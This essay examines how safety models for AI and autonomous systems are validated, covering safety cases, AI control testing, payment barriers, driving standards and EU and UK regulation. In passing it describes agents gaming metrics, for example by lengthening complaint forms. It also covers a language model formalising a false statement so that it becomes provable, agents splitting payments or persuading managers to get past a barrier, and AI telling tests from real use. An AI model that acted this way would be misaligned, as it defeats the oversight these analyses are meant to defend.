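Validation of the model is less likely to extend to an AI system that searches for plans, as capable agents do. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 points better than it is. If the agent compares a million plans, the average rises to about 4.9 points, even though the model is just as accurate, because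 a larger search tends to find a larger error.

Omissions are worse than random errors because they can all bias the result in the same direction. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce unresolved complaints, and the model counts a complaint as resolved when its ticket closes. A weak agent mostly solves customers' problems, because that is the obvious way to close tickets. A stronger one may discover that customers give up if the form is long enough, and the proof that every ticket closes within five days would still be valid.

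Processors have had this problem too. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data. Instruction set manuals generally describe what each operation computes but not how long it takes, so a program could be correct by the manual and still leak passwords to attackers who measured timing.

The AI that writes the proof is also an optimiser. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A language model translated this into formal logic and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. An agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to produce statements like this one.

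The defence against this is to make the system avoid whatever the model covers badly. Delgrange suggests building on a method that keeps a set of plausible models and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. This works well against errors on which the models disagree. But if every model in the set counts a closed ticket as a resolved complaint, the longer form will count as an improvement in all of them, and the method will accept it.

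### An impossibility theorem

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes each interaction as a string x containing the AI's input, its output and a policy. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy on that input.

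The theorem concerns any fixed formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. If the theory could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search its proofs until it found such a statement and print the x in it. The program needs only a description of the theory and the number n, so its length is at most a constant plus a multiple of log n, which is less than n for large n. The program would then be a description of x shorter than n, although the theory has proved that x has none.

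The argument is valid, but the obstacle lies entirely in the second half of the statement, K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove this once n exceeds some limit, whatever x describes. A verifier only has to prove P(x), which may be easy even when x is very complex. For example, if the policy limits a car's chosen speed to 30 km/h, the verifier can confirm compliance by reading one number, even if the input is hours of video whose random detail makes it enormously complex.

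Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. The speed example shows that this does not follow from the theorem and is false for any policy a program can check. Hasan proposes that each output carry its own proof of compliance, but this assumes that P(x) is provable after all. Verifying arbitrary programs does have limits. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Designers can often avoid these limits by building systems that are easier to check.

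The theorem also has no bearing on whether the model is right, because it takes the encoded input as given.

### Five conditions that helped engineers

Impossibility theorems therefore don't settle the question. It is more useful to ask whether the conditions that helped engineers validate their models also hold for open-ended AI.

The early version of ACAS X needed only five variables. An assistant's situation may depend on hundreds of facts, but the proofs about compiled code show that the number of variables matters less than it used to. Those proofs cover a huge number of states because the processor's designers have listed everything a state contains. Nobody has such a list for an assistant that reads a complaint. The sender's age, a threat hidden in polite language or a previous complaint may each matter, and the modeller cannot know in advance which will.

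**Known dynamics.** Aircraft obey physics and a processor's instructions have defined effects, but no comparable laws determine how a manager will react to an anonymous complaint. A modeller can allow every possible reaction, as in the clinic example, but then the assistant can guarantee very little, like the highway car among reckless drivers. The remaining guarantees mostly concern what the assistant itself does, such as never sending a record, rather than what happens to people afterwards.

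**Repeated trials.** Open-ended AI has an advantage here, because a popular assistant has more conversations in a day than the world's airliners make flights in a year. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million conversations without it. These are easy to collect, but one person judging them at a minute each would need about 25 years of full-time work. In practice another AI has to do most of the judging, and someone then has to validate that AI's judgement. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, which is least likely for new tasks, and some catastrophes would allow no second trial. Song and colleagues add that simple aspects of the experimental design can greatly change the results when an AI system's values are evaluated.

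**A stable setting.** Processor makers try to keep old programs running, so a model of an instruction set stays useful for years. An AI assistant's developer may change it every few months, its users learn new ways to use it, and attackers respond to each defence. Online calibration of the kind Delgrange proposes would help with gradual change. It would help less when one software release changes what a label means, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses, because the agent would first need to collect data on the new behaviour.

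Nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash, which is why one property could apply to 123 libraries. There is less agreement about other software faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns faults in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These rarely trigger automatic detectors, because a detector would have to encode those rules. An AI assistant presents the same difficulty with more at stake. People agree that it should not delete a hospital's records without permission, but they disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

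Of the five conditions, open-ended AI clearly meets only repeated trials, and only for common tasks. The other four hold for some of what an assistant does, and fail most often where the outcome depends on other people.

### How frontier safety cases handle the gaps

Developers of the most capable AI have mostly looked for safety arguments that need no model of society. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first kind avoids the modelling problem almost completely, because an AI that lacks a dangerous ability lacks it in every setting. But this argument stops working as AI becomes more capable.

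*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, develops the second kind for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company. Testers build a version of the agent that tries to leak secret data, and measure how often the safeguards stop it. This uses the optimiser for validation, because the testers are looking for whatever the designers left out. The argument also assumes that the testers' agent is at least as good at causing harm as the real one, and that the test setting is no harder to attack than the real company. These are claims about conformance, and they are difficult to support if the AI can tell a test from real use.

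Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, compare frontier AI with older critical systems in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worry that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and use methods that lack a theory of why the system should behave well. Drawing the boundary is a modelling choice. If the system is defined as only the language model, the safety case leaves out a manager who acts on its advice.

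They also stress that a critical system requires much more confidence than an everyday one. For an airliner, regulators typically want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, so aviation engineers rely heavily on understanding why a design works. Nobody has a comparable understanding of why a language model behaves as it does, so tests can't support claims that strong. They can support weaker claims, and a developer should say which kind it is making.

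### Narrow claims for bounded tasks

A developer can also leave the assistant open-ended and verify a small part of the system around it. Suppose an assistant may read, write and plan freely, but every payment it makes has to pass through a separate program that blocks payments above £500 unless a person has approved them.

The program's model needs only a few variables, such as the amount, the recipient and whether an approval is on record. Payment software has known rules, engineers can run the program millions of times, and the company can agree on the limit. With the methods used for the 123 libraries, AI could prove that the compiled code has the property. This is probably the most useful way to apply those results to the safety of open-ended AI, because attackers or a capable agent would otherwise look for bugs in the barrier.

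Such a barrier still needs validation. An agent could make 20 payments of £499, spending £9,980 without asking anyone, and the property would still hold. The designer can fix this by adding a running total to the state. The agent could then persuade a tired manager to approve a bad payment, and the property would hold again because the label "approved" records a click, whether or not the manager understood the request.

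These limits are easier to see when the claim is narrow. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. "No payment above £500 leaves the account without a recorded approval" is hard to misread, and a bank can test it. Proving it doesn't support the broader claim that "the assistant handles money ethically".

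Barriers of this kind work for actions that pass through a specific point, such as payments, deletions and messages to outside addresses. They work less well for advice, because the same sentence may help one reader and mislead another, and a program given only the sentence cannot determine which will happen.

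## Who chooses the model now, and who should?

Even the payment barrier depends on somebody deciding that a click counts as approval. In most of the cases so far, a system's developers or the researchers who studied it made decisions like this, usually because no rule gave the job to anyone else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the weights for the highway car, and Uber's self-driving unit chose to model a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as having no goal. But the FAA, a public authority, ran the ACAS X programme, and companies that use Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks review the variables themselves. Standards committees and legislators have begun to set rules for developers' choices, but the rules don't specify most of the numbers.

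### Assumptions without numbers

IEEE, an engineering association, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It lists assumptions about other road users that developers of self-driving cars must include in their safety models. When the car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume some limit on how hard that vehicle can brake:

β(t) ≤ βmax

Here β(t) is the vehicle's deceleration at time t. The standard requires a limit but does not give a value for βmax.

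IEEE (2022), a set of committee slides, explains how the committee arrived at the list. The committee worked out which movements could bring another road user closer to the car in each of several common situations, and required a bound on each movement. The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition does not specify how rare an event can be and still count as credible.

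The limit βmax is the front car's maximum braking in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. According to the slides, a German regulation does set a value, allowing developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the earlier example, raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthened the safe gap from 42 metres to 53.

The choice is much wider for pedestrians. The committee's review of published research found maximum speeds from 1.8 m/s, for people walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. At 1.8 m/s, someone 5 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 30 mph covers 37 metres. At 12.4 m/s, they would reach it in 0.4 seconds, and the car would cover only 5 metres, which is too short a distance to stop in. A developer who assumed the higher speed would have to make the car drive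 very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, a 2024 paper, notes that the standard leaves such refinements to regulators or manufacturers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, show what can happen when somebody sets the values. They used almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus and took the largest value recorded in each situation. For cyclists beside the car, the maximum sideways speed was 0.0 m/s across 73 cases. A developer who adopted that bound would assume that cyclists never swerve towards the car. But even if 73 independent cyclists all ride straight, as many as 4% of all cyclists might swerve.

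The standard also has a narrow scope. The committee's web page, IEEE's *WG*, says the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, so it would not have covered the changing labels in the Uber crash. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard does not prescribe how the self-driving car itself should behave or how to assess conformity. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding a complementary statement of what people near the car may reasonably expect from it.

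IEEE has since published a guide to choosing values, IEEE 3321. In May 2026 it was selling the approved draft of an amendment, 2846a, which adds situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists the committee's eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. None of the voting members represents pedestrians or cyclists.

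### What British and European law settles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft in a June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

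Most of the ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The government considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but rejected it because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results, local accident records are not always reliable, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, but without a numerical target somebody has to interpret "careful" for each vehicle.

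Under the sixth principle, developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This directly affects the choice of state abstraction, because nobody can check for such an increase in a model that merges wheelchair users with other pedestrians. Under the tenth, data about human drivers should come from comparable places and from people who were sober, attentive and following the rules. The government left out explainability because it thinks other rules should cover it.

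The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to identify, evaluate and control its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the supporting standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Standards matter here because they carry legal weight. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers that follow a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal can presume that they meet the requirements it covers, as the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, on quality management. The standard became applicable on 14 October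 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), would require each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company could therefore choose its own 2% limit for a delivery robot, as long as it had a process for doing so. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments on the draft until 11 November 2026. Under a temporary rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard that gets a positive result at this stage can skip the final vote, in which case the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

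### Experts, regulators and assessors

The best argument for leaving the choice to technical experts is that they can work out what an entry in a model implies. In the smart home example, the model's values looked sensible to a casual reader, but the home did not evacuate its residents. Experts also have a good record in aviation, where they agreed on a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites that limit as a precedent but argues that engineers alone should not set acceptable failure rates for AI. Aviation engineers had accident records to draw on, while AI is entering areas such as emergency triage, where society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate. The paper calls for public deliberation, which it says no major jurisdiction has completed.

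A regulator can impose the same number on every competitor. Without a common number, a company whose cars keep 111-metre gaps may lose customers to one whose cars keep 42-metre gaps. A regulator also answers to the public, at least indirectly. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) asks regulators to supply assumptions that a verifier can use, such as how many aircraft an airspace must hold or the longest acceptable wait for clearance. The drawback is that regulation can be slow, as the EU's postponements show.

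Independent assessors have no product to sell and see many systems, and UL 4600 already calls for them. The new EU regulation allows the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, to appoint outside experts and auditors. But assessors make modelling choices too. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* shows that if they test each vehicle against a fixed set of situations, the choice of situations affects which vehicles they can accept.

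### The people who bear the risk

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that affected people should have a say throughout development. They borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. It may matter a great deal which one we choose, but collecting more data does not settle the choice.

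Deciding what a model should represent can be hard in this sense. Developers may omit a feature that people would want to debate, or include one they should have left out. For example, the delivery robot can treat wheelchair users as a separate group only if its camera identifies disabled people in the street. Some wheelchair users may welcome this because it makes them safer, but others may not want a company to record their disability. The new EU regulation makes it easier, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect bias, but an engineer cannot learn from it what the people on the pavement would prefer.

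Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create channels for dissent and to treat an objection as a sign that the specification may need to change. Developers should reject features that are useful but inappropriate, and if people still disagree, not building the system should remain an option. Once the system is in use, people need "exit", the ability to stop using it, or "voice", the ability to influence it. A pedestrian can avoid the delivery robot only by avoiding the pavement, so voice matters more here. Dobbe and colleagues do not test this conceptual framework on a real project.

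IEEE 7000, a standard from 2021, turns a similar idea into a procedure. A project team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, then asks those people or their representatives which values are at stake. The questions draw on three moral theories, so they cover benefits and harms, effects on character, and duties. The team ranks the values, records them in a register and derives requirements that engineers can trace and test. For the robot, the register might include the safety of disabled pedestrians, but somebody would still have to notice that the state "pedestrian ahead" does not distinguish disabled pedestrians from others.

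In a trial published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had affected people build the decision model themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model for choosing who should receive a donation, either by comparing possible recipients or writing a scoring rule. A voting method then combined the models' rankings. The researchers reported that participants thought the models represented their beliefs, that the combined model distributed food more fairly, and that the work exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and involved only one charity. The models also shared a short list of factors, such as distance and poverty, so participants had more control over the weights than over the states.

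In the British government's research for its safety principles, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, people in six workshops discussed the "careful and competent" standard but did not build a model. They gave the standard moderate support but found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving by behaviour instead of statistics, and the draft principles also describe it that way.

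### Objections to consulting them

Many people cannot read a formal model, so they may approve one whose consequences they would reject. Checking the model against specific scenarios, as Dennis and Fisher propose, would avoid much of this problem if the affected people decided the right answer for each scenario. Affected people may also know facts that the designers lack, as the Nimrod's ground crews did.

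Consultation takes time and money. Six workshops are a small expense for principles that will govern every self-driving vehicle in Britain, but a large one for a model that an AI assistant will use once. For an assistant, it makes more sense to consult people about labels and limits that thousands of tasks will share.

Organised interests can also capture the process. A company that selects the participants can pick people likely to agree with it, and a campaign group may speak for people who never chose it. This objection is serious, but it also applies to expert committees. All eight voting members of the IEEE committee have a commercial interest in automated driving. Excluding them would be a mistake, because they also have much of the relevant knowledge. A better remedy would be to give votes to groups that represent pedestrians and cyclists.

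Finally, the people consulted may disagree. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. But disagreement does not always affect the verdict. Suppose that three groups want to limit the delivery robot's near-miss risk to 1%, 2% and 5%. If the model separates pedestrians on foot, who face a 1% risk, from wheelchair users, who face 10%, the robot fails all three limits because the risk to wheelchair users is too high. If the model merges them, the average risk is 1.45%, so the robot fails the 1% limit but meets the other two, and the verdict depends on whose limit the developer uses.

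These arguments favour dividing the work. Experts are best placed to estimate probabilities and check that simplifications are conservative. Regulators should set limits that bind competing companies. The people at risk should be able to propose states and labels before anyone starts the proof, because a specification cannot forbid a harm that the model does not represent. This would be slower than leaving everything to the developer, so it is worth doing mainly for models that affect many people or could cause serious harm.

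### A disclosure record

Outsiders cannot contest choices they cannot see. The record below is a new proposal for making those choices visible, and its figures are invented. It concerns one obligation verified in the model, that the delivery robot ought to keep the risk of a near miss at or below 2% in each encounter with a pedestrian.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| State and what it merges | "Pedestrian ahead" merges people on foot (95% of encounters) with wheelchair users (5%) |
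| Label and who assigns it | "Near miss" means passing within 30 cm; the company's test engineers chose the distance and label the recordings |
| Actions | Pass slowly or pass at full speed |
| Agents left out | The pedestrian is a chance event; cyclists and other robots do not appear |
| Values | A near miss costs 100 and the delay from passing slowly costs 1; the product team chose both |
| Threshold and horizon | 2% for one encounter; the company chose both |

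Passing slowly carries the same risks as before, 1.45% on average. At full speed the risks are 3% for people on foot and 23% for wheelchair users, or 4% on average. The expected cost is therefore 1 + 0.0145 × 100 = 2.45 for passing slowly and 4 for full speed. Passing slowly is the only optimal action and keeps the average risk below 2%, so the obligation holds.

The second part of the record lists the alternatives that the company tried:

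| Change to the model | Best action | Near-miss risk | Does the obligation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass slowly | 1.45% | Yes |
| A near miss costs 200 | Pass slowly | 1.45% | Yes |
| A near miss costs 30 | Full speed | 4% | No |
| The limit is 1% | Pass slowly | 1.45% | No |
| Wheelchair users are 12% of encounters | Pass slowly | 2.08% | No |
| Wheelchair users have their own state | Pass slowly | 1% on foot, 10% in a wheelchair | No, for wheelchair users |
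| They have their own state, and the robot can stop | Stop for wheelchair users, pass others slowly | 1% on foot, 0.1% in a wheelchair | Yes |

In the last row, stopping costs 5.1 (5 for the delay and 0.1 for the remaining 0.1% risk), much less than the 11 for passing a wheelchair user slowly. If the company had added the option to stop but kept the merged state, the robot would never have used it, because passing slowly costs only 2.45 on average in that state. Designers can therefore use the record to repair the model, just as critics can use it to find what is wrong.

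A company could fill the second table with harmless changes, so regulators, assessors and affected groups should be able to ask for extra rows.

Existing duties cover part of this. The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system optimises. It does not expressly require a record of which reasonable alternatives would have changed the result. That record could go in the risk management file that the draft European standard calls for, or in the safety case that manufacturers would need under a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving. In June 2026, the British government expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

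Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation, in accessible language, through market surveillance authorities when they need it for their work. A wheelchair users' association does not have this power and would have to persuade one of those bodies to request the documentation.
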